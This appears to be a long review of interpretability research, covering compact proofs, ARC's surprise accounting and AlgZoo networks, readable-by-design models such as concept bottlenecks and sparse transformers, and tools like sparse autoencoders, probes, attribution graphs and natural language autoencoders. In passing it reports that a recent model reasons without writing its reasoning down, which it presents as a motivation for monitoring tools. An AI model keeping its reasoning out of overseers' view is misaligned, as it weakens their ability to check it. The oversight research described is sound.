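Researchers have also disagreed about how networks perform a related task, predicting the result of applying one shuffle of five cards after another. There are 120 shuffles, so 14,400 pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks use a general form of the circle method, with matrices in place of angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiment and concluded instead that the units respond to whole classes of related shuffles. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards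 a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual units correctly but not how the units work together.

The coset paper supported its account with interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results again favoured it. They concluded that interventions can refute an explanation but give weaker evidence in its favour.

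### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If we really understand a network, we should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, such as 95%, with much less work than it would take to run the network on every input.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The explanation is short. The network gives each number a share of its attention, which grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number, so 40 gets roughly 480 times as much as 35. It then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares.

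A proof consists of a program that calculates a lower limit on accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates it, whatever the weights. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs. Four of them show the pattern:

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
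| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lumps together numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replaces some weights with simple approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The saving in the second row comes from how the network mixes its inputs. Suppose the input is 40, 12, 7, 20. The proof treats the last number separately because it has a special role in this network. The output is a weighted mixture, so if the network is right when the second and third numbers are both 12 and when they are both 7, it is also right when they are 12 and 7.

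The third row also relies on the explanation's claim that small numbers get little attention. The limits get looser because the explanation isn't exactly true of the weights. Each approximation leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three sets of weights separately, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. That would be a serious obstacle in deep networks, where errors pass through many layers.

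Among proofs of the same length, the limit was tighter for networks whose weights fitted the approximation better. A proof can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends this measure for any mechanistic explanation.

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on the five-card shuffles. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They could prove nothing for about half of the networks, and many of those, on inspection, worked differently from the explanation. Using the coset account, they could prove nothing for any network. That account may still have value, because a proof can also fail when an explanation is translated into it clumsily. But the explanation that succeeded must have captured most of what matters in those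 45 networks.

### Counting surprise

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) suggests assuming that the remainders have no pattern until someone points one out. The argument that there are infinitely many twin primes makes the same kind of assumption about primes. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimate under this assumption was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

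When ARC gave up proof, it also lost proof's measure of quality and needed another. *Surprise accounting* measures how surprising a fact about a network still is once we have the explanation, then adds the surprise in the explanation itself. Both are measured in bits, like the surprise in Suzuki and Wang's inequality, so an event with a one in two chance of happening carries 1 bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 106 bits, of surprise, for a total of 107. One half of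 the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Showing this takes 22 matches between the halves, at 1 bit each, and leaves no surprise. With the 1 bit for the OR gate, the total is 23 bits.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the network. Training picks out a rare setting of the weights. If it took about 40 bits of selection to find a network this accurate, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise is complete. A higher total means there may be a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has only memorised facts, provided no shorter explanation exists.

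The counts depend on which alternatives are considered. The OR gate adds 1 bit only because ARC considers AND as the single alternative. For a real network, someone has to choose the alternatives, and the total can change with the choice.

### A network with ten weights

In January 2026 ARC published *AlgoZoo*, a set of small trained networks intended as test cases, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC has spent the longest on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has 10 weights and reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

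The network has two units, p and q. After some rescaling that doesn't affect its answers, the first number sets them to

p = max(0, x0), q = max(0, −x0)

and the second number updates them to

p′ = max(0, x1 − αp + βq), q′ = max(0, −x1 + γp − δq)

The network compares p′ and q′ using a separate set of weights, and picks the first position if p′ outweighs q′ and the second if q′ outweighs p′. If α, β, γ and δ were all 1, p′ would be max(0, x1 − x0) and q′ would be max(0, x0 − x1). For the inputs 3 and 1, p′ would be 0 and q′ would be 2, so the network would pick the second position, which is correct. ARC set the weights by hand in this way and got a network that is never wrong.

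In the trained network, α and δ are between 0 and 1, and β and γ are at least 1. Each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, which divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, depending on which units are above zero. In each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's equals a<sub>0</sub>x0 − a<sub>1</sub>x1 for some positive numbers a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>.

In four of the wedges, only one of p′ and q′ is above zero, and the network's answer is always right. For example, if x0 is positive and x1 is more than γ times as large as x0, q′ is 0, so the network picks the first position, which is correct because x1 is the larger number.

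The other two wedges contain the line x0 = x1, and both units are above zero there. The network is right everywhere in these wedges only if a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub> are equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>). If x0 is 1, for instance, the network can go wrong only when x1 is within about 0.0005 of 1. The errors fall in two slivers, one in each wedge, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Confirming this rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of test inputs.

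ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether α, β, γ and δ are above or below 1.
- 4 bits for whether a<sub>0</sub> or a<sub>1</sub> is larger in each of the four easy wedges.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. It could be 36, because in the easy wedges the ratio of a<sub>0</sub> to a<sub>1</sub> is α, β, γ or δ, which the first item already covers. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training did, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get so few errors. It therefore regards the network as fully understood. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured the selection directly, but there seems to be little else to learn about this network.

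### From 32 weights to 432

The next network takes three numbers as input and has four units and 32 weights. It is right 98.5% of the time. Going through it wedge by wedge would take too many checks, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many wedges alike. This estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as random sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

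The third network takes ten numbers as input and has 16 units and 432 weights. It is right 95.3% of the time. Each unit is either on or off at each of the ten steps, which makes 160 on/off settings, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking every wedge would produce far more total surprise than there are bits in the weights.

ARC looked for features instead, and found that units 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous step, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. If the list starts 3, 5, 4, the two units hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Three more units hold a maximum minus the newest number. Unit 7 takes the maximum of all the numbers so far, unit 6 leaves out the number just before the newest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. Leaving out a number lowers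 the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these features carry information about where the largest number was. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

This covers five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to those of the handmade network. ARC also hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations, which grow for the more complicated units. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained one fails on 4.7% of lists. Nanda and colleagues could leave out their network's imperfections because it hardly made mistakes, but here the mistakes are a large part of what needs explaining.

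ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure, with an error no larger than random sampling would give for the same amount of computing. This applies the matching sampling principle to one small network. Matching sampling here isn't a very demanding standard. Testing the network on a thousand random lists estimates its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and each list takes only a few thousand arithmetic operations. ARC would still consider success a major research breakthrough.

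Readers who commented on *AlgZoo* made some progress. One found that four of the units closely follow a formula in the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network got every answer right when all the inputs except the two largest were set to zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its mistakes. The same reader found that removing almost any of the units badly hurt accuracy, and that the activations follow a spiral over time, with the angle encoding the position. The output seemed to work differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. ARC asked whether this analysis could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. The reader replied with a more detailed analysis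 but no estimate.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution, and Christiano wrote that year that ARC could not yet explain even these tiny networks. jamesrahenry reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments in nearly every late write-up from ARC's estimation contest, though the networks in that contest had random weights, so there was no learned algorithm to find. The AlgZoo challenge also seems well suited to agents, since a program can score every attempt.

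### Size, depth or density

The network for modular addition has about 226,000 weights, over 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain, so size alone is not what makes a network hard to explain. The larger network is easier to understand because its weights are very regular, and ten patterns can replace tens of thousands of numbers. Regularity also helped with the Jane Street puzzle. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how one solver discovered that the network's millions of nodes were of only a few kinds.

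Depth matters more, because both the number of wedges and the worst-case error in a proof can grow quickly with each successive computation. The AlgZoo network applies its weights ten times, whereas the networks for addition and for finding the largest of four numbers have a single layer. But the Jane Street network had 2,721 layers and a one-sentence explanation, so a deep network can still have a short explanation if its layers repeat something recognisable.

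Density is probably the main difficulty in the 432-weight network. ARC understood the units with few strong connections and got stuck on the rest. Its handmade solution needs 22 units, and the trained network has only 16, so training may have made each unit serve several purposes. This is one reason some researchers train networks to have few connections. But three networks of one kind are too few to separate the effects of density and depth, since the 432-weight network is also the deepest. Researchers could separate them by training networks of the same size and depth but different numbers of connections, and comparing how well people can estimate their accuracy.

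### Do these successes carry over?

ARC argues that being able to explain these small networks is a minimum requirement for explaining language models completely. Language models easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a network that does only one of them. This is convincing for complete explanations, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to know only why a model refused one request, because that explanation may not involve the parts of the model that do these tasks.

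The reverse inference, from explained small networks to large ones, is much weaker. Researchers chose tasks with a known mathematical structure, and they recognised sines and cosines, or classes of shuffles, because mathematicians had already described them. No such theory exists for most of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues also stress that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measurements apply only to one task. Success with one network doesn't guarantee success with another, even on the same task. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks in the same way from different random starting weights, and could verify their explanation for only about half.

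A solution to ARC's challenge might not be readable either. ARC expects that it would have to combine features like the running maximum with large numbers of case-by-case checks, done mostly by an algorithm. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

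## Networks built to be explained

ARC could not fully explain a trained network with 432 weights, yet it built a network for the same task by hand and knew what every unit did. This suggests choosing or training networks that people can read, instead of trying to explain whatever training happens to produce. On this view, readable explanations are possible for systems made to have them, but people should not count on them for other systems. Rudin argues for this approach chiefly in decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment.

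### Rudin's two premises

The argument's two premises are that an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and that readable models often perform just as well. If both are true, people who make high-stakes decisions lose little by using a readable model, and they get an explanation that is what the model computes.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of an original model's outputs. The explanation is wrong wherever the two differ. If they never differed, the simpler model could replace the original, so the original would never really have been opaque.

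This is sound for a model meant to stand in for another one. It doesn't apply to a true partial explanation such as "the applicant's debt was too high", which isn't meant to reproduce the whole network. It also doesn't show which networks are opaque. People who traced the Jane Street network's connections couldn't explain it until one solver recognised MD5, and then one sentence described it exactly. By Rudin's definition, it had been readable all along. The first premise is therefore a good reason to distrust unchecked explanations, but a weak reason to think that ordinary networks have no good ones.

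Rudin also objects to explanations that are true but leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so they showed which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them.

People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.

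### Tables of data

The second premise has the most support for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for anyone its rules don't cover. On data from Broward County, Florida, it and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so this comparison doesn't show that three rules can replace a good neural network. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable and opaque machine learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, and a readable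 model did as well as the opaque ones.

Rudin explains this with the *Rashomon set*, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. When the data leave a lot of uncertainty, this set is large and varied, so it probably contains a simple model. The same reasoning suggests that the premise will fail when a task is intricate and its answers are nearly certain, because few models do well and there is no particular reason for any of them to be simple.

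A readable model can also lead to better data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well readable models perform.

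*Additive models* are among the most popular readable designs for tables. They compute

score = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

where each f depends on a single input. The lending network is an example, with f<sub>1</sub> equal to income and f<sub>2</sub> equal to −4 max(0, debt − 2). A reader can plot each f as a curve and add up the heights. As Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) describe in *Additive Models Explained*, the curves may be smooth polynomials, small neural networks or collections of decision trees, and the choice affects how hard it is to compute explanations.

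An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who take neither or both of two alternative drugs. In an additive model, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for "only the first" and "only the second". If the first two scores are above the cut-off, at least one of the others must be too, so the model wrongly flags some patients who take only one drug. Letting some curves depend on several inputs fixes this but makes the model harder to explain.

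People can also misread the plots. Software usually draws each curve by sampling points, and Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the samples can miss a narrow dip. A reader might then conclude that one input guarantees an approval when a small change in another input would reverse the decision. They instead use a verifier to bound the lowest value of each curve near the applicant's data, rank the inputs by how far each could lower the score, and search the ranking for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision.

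### Images

Short rules about pixels make little sense, so Rudin starts from how people explain what they see. A birdwatcher, for example, might point to a sparrow's head and throat. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that classify images similarly. During training, the network selects parts of the training photographs as *prototypes*, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To label a new photograph, it scores how closely parts of the photograph resemble each prototype, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the label.

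Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. The prototypes are part of the sum that produces the decision, so the explanation isn't invented afterwards. But an ordinary deep network still computes how closely an image patch resembles a prototype, and the design doesn't explain why it scores two patches as similar. It could be responding to the shape of the head or to the colour of the background.

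Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, instead train a network to output a sufficient reason along with its label:

1. The network reads an image and outputs a label, plus a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason.
2. The training program keeps those pixels, changes the others and runs the network again.
3. Training penalises a wrong label, a label that changes on the second run, and a large set of pixels.

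For images, the program looked for the small changes most likely to flip the label. For texts, one version replaced the other words with a blank. The first three rows of the table give the results for images, and the last two give the results for texts.

| Task | Share of the input in the reason | Reasons that held up | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
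| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |

The network gives its reason almost instantly, whereas methods applied after training took two to four and a half minutes per ImageNet image. Training it takes about twice as much computation as usual. The reasons are not guaranteed to be sufficient, and on ImageNet almost a fifth were not.

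The sufficient reasons for images are also less informative than they seem. A reason that covers 1.4% of a handwritten digit contains about 11 of its 784 pixels, too few for anyone to recognise the digit. Those pixels are sufficient only because the test lets the other pixels change just slightly, which leaves most of the digit intact. If changes that small could never alter the network's answer, even an empty set of pixels would pass the test.

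For images, a network can often be given a readable final step with little loss of accuracy, but most of the network beneath that step stays as hard to read as before.

### Named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* model scores its input on concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores alone, often with a weighted sum. Training it requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answers. A user can see which concepts affected the answer, and can change a score that looks wrong to see how the answer changes.

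Explanations based on named concepts fail if a concept also carries unnamed information, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose a lender's network must pass everything through a single score for "high debt". After training, the score might be 0.9 for indebted applicants from one district and 0.8 for those from another. A reader would take both as "yes". If the final step refuses anyone above 0.85, it refuses indebted applicants from the first district and accepts those from the second, but the explanation for each refusal is still "high debt". Forcing every score to be 0 or 1 prevents this, but the model then loses any useful information that the names leave out.

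Language involves far more concepts than anyone could list by hand. Steerling, which seems to be the largest language model built to be readable as of late 2026, has 8 billion weights. To build it, the company Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling also has an unnamed channel for information the labels don't cover, and training pushes this channel to carry different information from the named concepts.

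The concept layer comes just before the output. If concept i has strength a<sub>i</sub> and direction c<sub>i</sub>, u is the unnamed remainder, and W<sub>y</sub> holds the output weights for the token y, then the score of y is

Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> (c<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>y</sub>) + u · W<sub>y</sub>

This sum is exact, so anyone can read off how much each concept added to a token's score, or remove a concept and see what changes. Erasing words produces texts unlike anything in a model's training data. Steerling reduces this problem because it is trained to fill in masked words, and so learns a way to represent a missing word.

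*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares Steerling with open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the other models were trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. In smaller models whose training computation varied by a factor of about a thousand, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with size. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and sent more of their output through them. This is good evidence that a concept layer doesn't hinder scaling. But Steerling is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, and the comparison doesn't include the leading commercial models.

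A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look readable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because the concepts do contribute to each token's score. But the sum can't show that a concept's score carries only the information its name suggests, so leakage remains possible. The sum also describes only the last step. If Steerling answers an arithmetic question with "56", the explanation might be that the concept "multiplication" raised that token's score. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers got 56 instead of 54.

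### Mostly zero weights

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the steps inside a language model readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

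The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

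The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly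 predicting a new kind of mistake is much stronger evidence for an explanation than matching outputs already seen.

Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several units. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

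Such models may help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation type from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a test on a different task.

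Follow-up work in 2026 studied small models more closely but did not produce much larger ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the limit of tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one short description could describe when a single weight matters. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for those places, such as "near a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The best rule for each weight then had to pass the same test on new text.

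About 15% of the non-zero weights passed in the OpenAI model and 10% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories. Only 1.5% passed in the ordinary version of Drori's model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but most of the weights that remain have no short description. Some of them may have several uses, each readable.

An alternative is to limit how many units are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 hidden units, of which only 8 are active for any token. They asked a language model to describe what each of 100 units responds to, and then to predict from that description whether the unit would be active on new text. The language model was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in an ordinary model that predicted text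 equally well and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced the sparse model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 units.

They then trained an ordinary layer to copy one of the sparse layers. Each of its units mixed about 150 of the sparse units, which illustrates why single units in ordinary networks are so hard to describe. Cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 required a layer about 2.3 times wider to keep the same accuracy. This is a much better trade-off than the one for zero weights, but it comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories.

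### Making claims about activations checkable

A developer may not need the whole model to be readable. It may be enough to check certain claims about what the model is representing, such as another tool's English description of its activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes training the model so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations.

During training, small linear formulas predict this information from the activations. Their error, multiplied by a weight w, is added to the model's usual training error. In the main test, on a small language model called Pythia-160M, the information was whether each of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. Because the formulas could have adapted to the model, Dingeto checked the results with new ones fitted after training.

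With 64 words, the model's loss rose by 0.010 *nats*, which means the probability it gives to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. This is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a fall in probability of 13 to 18%. After this training, a new formula ranked a true claim about the text above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model without the training. Dingeto also had an adversary replace true words in a description with the false words that scored best on a common automatic test of how well another network can rebuild the activations from the description. The formula still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while the formula for the ordinary model did no better than guessing. Against an adversary that knew the formula and worked against it, the two figures fell to 91% and 24%.

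The developer has to choose the information in advance, because the training gave no advantage for words that weren't on the list. The formulas also have to be kept in any further training, since without them the information becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps. Dingeto's formulas show only what the activations contain. Replacing the activations hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the model may store the information in a readable form but make its decisions some other way.

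## Tools meant for any language model

Nearly all the language models people use come from ordinary training, which does nothing to make them readable. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate parts of a trained model's computation into English without changing the model. The newer tools produce output that is easier to read but harder to check.

### Labels for neurons

The simplest thing to label is a single hidden unit, or *neuron*. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had a language model label the neurons of GPT-2. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new text, much as Korznikov and colleagues later did. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that this test can't distinguish a label for what the neuron does from a label for something that usually occurs alongside it.

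Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In another 2023 study, of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network has more features than neurons and so spreads each feature over several neurons. Suppose a network represents "cat" by activating neurons 1 and 2, "bread" by 3 and 4, "chair" by 1 and 3, and "boat" by 2 and 4. Neuron 1 is then active for both cats and chairs, so neither label fits it. Using pairs lets the network represent more features, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But cat and bread together activate the same four neurons as chair and boat together, so the scheme works only if few features are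 present at once.

Cammarata now thinks that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Many apparent mixtures came from a neuron's job broadening during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". These figures come from an informal essay and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes. They also use a different measure from the 1.7%, so the gap between the two doesn't measure progress. If the estimate is roughly right, though, researchers gave up on neurons too early. Even then, explaining a decision would require showing how the neurons combine, as well as labeling each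 one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accept superposition need a way to separate the overlapping features. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input from an internal code. In a *sparse autoencoder*, the code usually has many more units than the input has numbers, but only a few of them may be active at a time. Let h be the list of a model's activations at one layer for one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

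h ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>

where each d<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as h, and f<sub>i</sub> is its strength, which is never negative. In the usual version, training minimises

‖h − Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the squared error. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalises every active direction, so most strengths end up at zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would find the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) for "cat", and a passage about cats would activate only that direction.

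*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. But neither term in the formula rewards readable directions. Someone still has to name each direction by looking at the text that activates it, so the names have the same weakness as neuron labels.

Later results were discouraging. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular account from Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that many features were vaguer than they first seemed. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

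The features also never add up exactly to h, and losing the remainder makes the model's predictions worse. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

Simpler tools often work better for practical tasks. One is the *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labeled examples, such as statements known to be honest or dishonest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and Astral Codex Ten describes a similar outcome for lie detection. But a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, while an autoencoder may reveal a feature that nobody expected.

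### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how features combine to produce one output. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital, Austin, or has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

They first trained a substitute, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's hidden units using sparse features that people can label. For this one question, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph showed a "Texas" feature that became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This change would not be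 expected if the model had only memorised the question and its answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a graph explains the substitute. Researchers accept a substitute if its outputs match the original's, but it may compute them differently, like the look-alike rule for the lending network. The intervention reduces this problem because the original model answers "Sacramento", although the feature the researchers manipulated still belongs to the substitute.

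The Dallas graph is good evidence about one decision, but Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in successful cases, a graph captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

### Natural language autoencoders

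In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool whose internal representation is English text, so nobody has to label it. Such a tool is useful partly because models' written reasoning may be revealing less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

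Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, leave the model they are studying unchanged and train two copies of it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) processes an activation in three steps:

1. The original model reads a text. The researchers record h, its activations at one layer for one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescale the list to length 1.
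2. The *verbalizer*, a full copy of the model, reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, a scaled version of h replaces the numbers that would normally represent a token. The verbalizer then writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z but never sees h. The researchers take its activations on the last token, apply a learned linear adjustment, and treat the result as its guess R(z).

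Training minimises the loss, which is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖<sup>2</sup>]

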